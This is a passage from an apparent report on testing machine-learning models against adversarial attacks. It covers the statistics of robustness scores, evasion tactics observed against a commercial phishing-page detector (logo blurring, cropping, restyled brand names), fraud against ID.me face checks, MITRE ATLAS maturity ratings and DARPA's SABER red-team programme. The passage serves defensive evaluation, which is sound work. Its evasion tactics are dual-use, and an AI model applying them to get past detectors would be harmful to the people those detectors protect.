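| Check by people | Whether they notice the change, if it has to be subtle | The same, at normal playback speed | The label they give without seeing the original |

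Robust accuracies from different tasks can't be ranked against each other, because a program that ignores its input scores differently on each task. Labelling every pixel "background" would get about 74% on Pascal VOC, and giving the same answer every time would get 50% on IMDB and about 1% on UCF101. Under attack, an adversarially trained segmenter classified 71.7% of Pascal VOC pixels correctly, and a BERT trained with FreeLB++ classified 45.3% of IMDB reviews correctly, both below those baselines. The best adversarially trained video classifier without a repair network beat its baseline, classifying 42.2% of UCF101 clips correctly at the smallest attack budget tested.

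Attack budgets for text and images aren't comparable. Nobody can say how many replaced words equal a change of eight brightness levels, and dividing each model's score under attack by its clean score wouldn't solve this. A comparison makes sense only when two models perform the same task on the same data, under the same budget and equally strong attacks.

### How much chance can explain

With compression as a defence, Armory's video model had 38% accuracy on 100 clips under highly visible flicker. If p is the measured accuracy and n the number of clips, an approximate 95% interval is

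p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here the square root is √(0.38 × 0.62/100), or 0.0485, so the margin is about 9.5 percentage points. The true accuracy under this attack could plausibly be from 28.5% to 47.5%. Cutting the margin to three points would take about 1,000 clips, and cutting it to one point about 9,000.

If two models are tested on separate sets of 100 clips, a difference of less than about 13 points near this accuracy could easily be due to chance. Testing both on the same clips is more informative, because only the clips where their results differ matter. Suppose one defence gets 38 clips right and another gets 44. If the second alone is right on eight clips and the first alone is right on two, chance would produce a split at least that uneven 11% of the time. If the second alone is right on six and the first alone on none, the figure is 3%. The totals are the same in both cases, so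 testers should publish the result for each clip.

Small tests can still reveal large differences. On 30 clips under AutoAttack, VideoPure had 73.3% accuracy and DiffPure had 26.7%. Each figure has a margin of about 16 points, but the gap of 47 points is far too large to blame on chance. (The formula fails at the extremes. If a model gets none of 100 clips right, the margin comes out as zero, but its true accuracy could still be about 3%.)

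In segmentation, n is the number of images, not pixels, because pixels in the same scene tend to fail together. A hundred street scenes give an n of 100, even though they contain tens of millions of pixels. To estimate the uncertainty in mIoU, a tester can draw 100 images at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recalculate the score. After 1,000 repetitions, the range containing the middle 95% of the scores is the 95% confidence interval.

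None of these intervals accounts for the possibility of a stronger attack. A test on a million clips would measure accuracy under weak PGD very precisely, but accuracy under the worst-case attack could still be far lower.

### What attackers did to a phishing detector

So far this section has judged robustness claims against the strongest attack, but real attackers may use something much simpler. The best-known evidence comes from commercial software that detects phishing websites, which imitate well-known brands to steal passwords. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes one such system, whose neural networks compare a screenshot of each site with the genuine pages of known brands. The system blocks a site if its confidence that the site imitates one of them is high, lets the site through if its confidence is low, and queues anything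 in between for human analysts.

Apruzzese and colleagues studied pages that a detector of this kind was uncertain about. Vassilev and colleagues report 4,600 such pages, while Apruzzese and colleagues mention 9,000 in July 2022 alone. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. Apruzzese's team picked out 100 adversarial pages from the rest, so 100 in 4,600 isn't an estimate of how common adversarial pages were.

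*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) lists the tactics that two researchers inferred from 100 webpages. The most common were changing the style of the company name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20). Masking appeared on only three pages, and some pages combined several tactics. The researchers found no sign that the attackers had used optimisation, but nobody could ask the attackers what they had intended.

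The researchers' sampling method may have missed stronger attacks. If an attacker had optimised a page well enough to make the detector's confidence low, the system would have let it through without sending it to the analysts. The study therefore shows that simple tricks work on a commercial detector, but it is weaker evidence that attackers use nothing else. Apruzzese and colleagues also found no gradient-based attacks in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, but acknowledge that they can't prove real attackers don't compute gradients.

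A phishing page must fool a person as well as get past the detector. Draganovic and colleagues showed evasive pages to 126 people who didn't know that the study was about phishing. Some pages fooled most participants, including IT experts, while others were easy to recognise. In the 2024 study, which used changes made in a laboratory, people recognised 87% of phishing pages with a typo in the brand name, but only 27% of long pages with an extra image at the bottom, which they had to scroll to see. An owner should first fix the evasions that fool both the detector and the user.

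Attackers also target identity checks. Vassilev and colleagues report that the face recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool it in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or showed images and videos of someone else. Prosecutors said that one man had used wigs to get fake driving licences verified in a $2.5 million fraud.

### Maturity ratings in ATLAS

MITRE now rates the evidence for each technique in its ATLAS catalogue. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels:

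- "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in research.
- "Demonstrated" means that it has worked in a red-team exercise, where testers play the attacker, or on a realistic AI system.
- "Realized" means that an attacker has used it in a real incident.

*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a new filter that lets defenders sort techniques by these levels.

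In the 2026.07 data file, MITRE ATLAS rates "Evade AI Model" and "Craft Adversarial Data" as "realized". Manual modification is the only variant of the second technique with that rating. White-box optimisation, black-box optimisation and black-box transfer are rated "demonstrated", as are backdoor triggers and attacks through the physical environment. These ratings agree with the phishing study. The "Evade AI Model" entry also covers deepfakes, so its rating does not show that criminals are already running PGD.

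The ratings don't show how often an attack happens or how much damage it does. A single incident is enough for a "realized" rating, and a technique can stay at "demonstrated" because victims never noticed or reported it. Vassilev and colleagues class several evasions in the catalogue, including attacks on Cylance's malware detector and a Palo Alto Networks detector of malware traffic, as demonstrations by researchers that did not lead to attacks in the wild.

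### SABER

DARPA's earlier GARD programme tested defences mainly in controlled settings. Its successor in this area, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), starts from the view that adversarial attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", according to DARPA's *SABER* page. DARPA concludes that the risk to military systems is largely unknown rather than small.

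DARPA's 24-month SABER programme will build a red team to attack autonomous ground and air vehicles in a series of realistic exercises, according to the agency's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). The team will get different amounts of information about each system, so the exercises should show how much an attacker gains from inside knowledge. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the team must also consider several sensors at once, such as cameras with lidar on the ground and cameras with thermal imaging in the air.

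DARPA awarded at least three contracts for this work in 2026:

| Company | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems | $3.9 million | Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) |
| Lockheed Martin | Up to $4.7 million | HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* |
| Kitware | $4 million | Kitware (2026) |

Kitware leads the work on physical attacks under a two-year contract announced in May, so full results are unlikely before 2028. These results may also be of limited use to civilian owners, because few delivery robots or driver-assistance systems face an opponent who can combine a printed pattern with hacking and radio jamming.

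### Worst-case tests or cheap attacks?

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that researchers should pay more attention to what an attack costs, because attackers choose the cheapest method that works. The number of queries doesn't fully measure that cost. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, but the third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winners submitted theirs last. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing instead of optimisation. Only three of the 88 papers gave any cost in money, and none included people's time.

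Real systems also give attackers less information and access than most tests assume. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and the first ones block attacks that need many queries. Its response is delayed, so a spammer may not know which change caused a block or whether machine learning was involved. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore see value in defences even if they stop only attackers with limited knowledge.

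*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) takes this argument further for software that detects network intrusions. Outsiders can't see such a model's gradients or easily query it, so the paper argues that most defences against gradient attacks add little protection for the resources they use. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases, mostly from ATLAS. In some, a successful attack wouldn't have given a real attacker what they wanted. In others, the attackers were academics, and it was unclear who else would have a motive.

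Worst-case testing is useful because attackers can change their methods after a system is in use. ATLAS points out that they could use free research libraries such as Foolbox. Testing with gradients also saves the defender time, even if the attacker doesn't use them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker without gradients could run much the same search as the paper's gradient attack by trying random changes and keeping the best. A white-box test can reveal a weakness before such an attacker finds it.

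The argument for testing with low-effort attacks is most convincing when attackers can't inspect the model and get little feedback from it, as with many spam filters. It is much less convincing for a segmenter in a car that anyone can buy and take apart.

Worst-case tests can also miss simple attacks. Cropping or blurring a logo can change pixels by far more than 8/255, so a detector could pass the strongest PGD test at that budget and still miss a blurred logo. An owner with little money should therefore start with changes that are quick to make by hand, such as crops, blurs, misspellings and added borders. If the model fails, there is little point in paying for an elaborate attack until it is fixed. Researchers who publish a robustness claim need to run the worst-case test as well, because they can't know who will attack the systems that rely on it.
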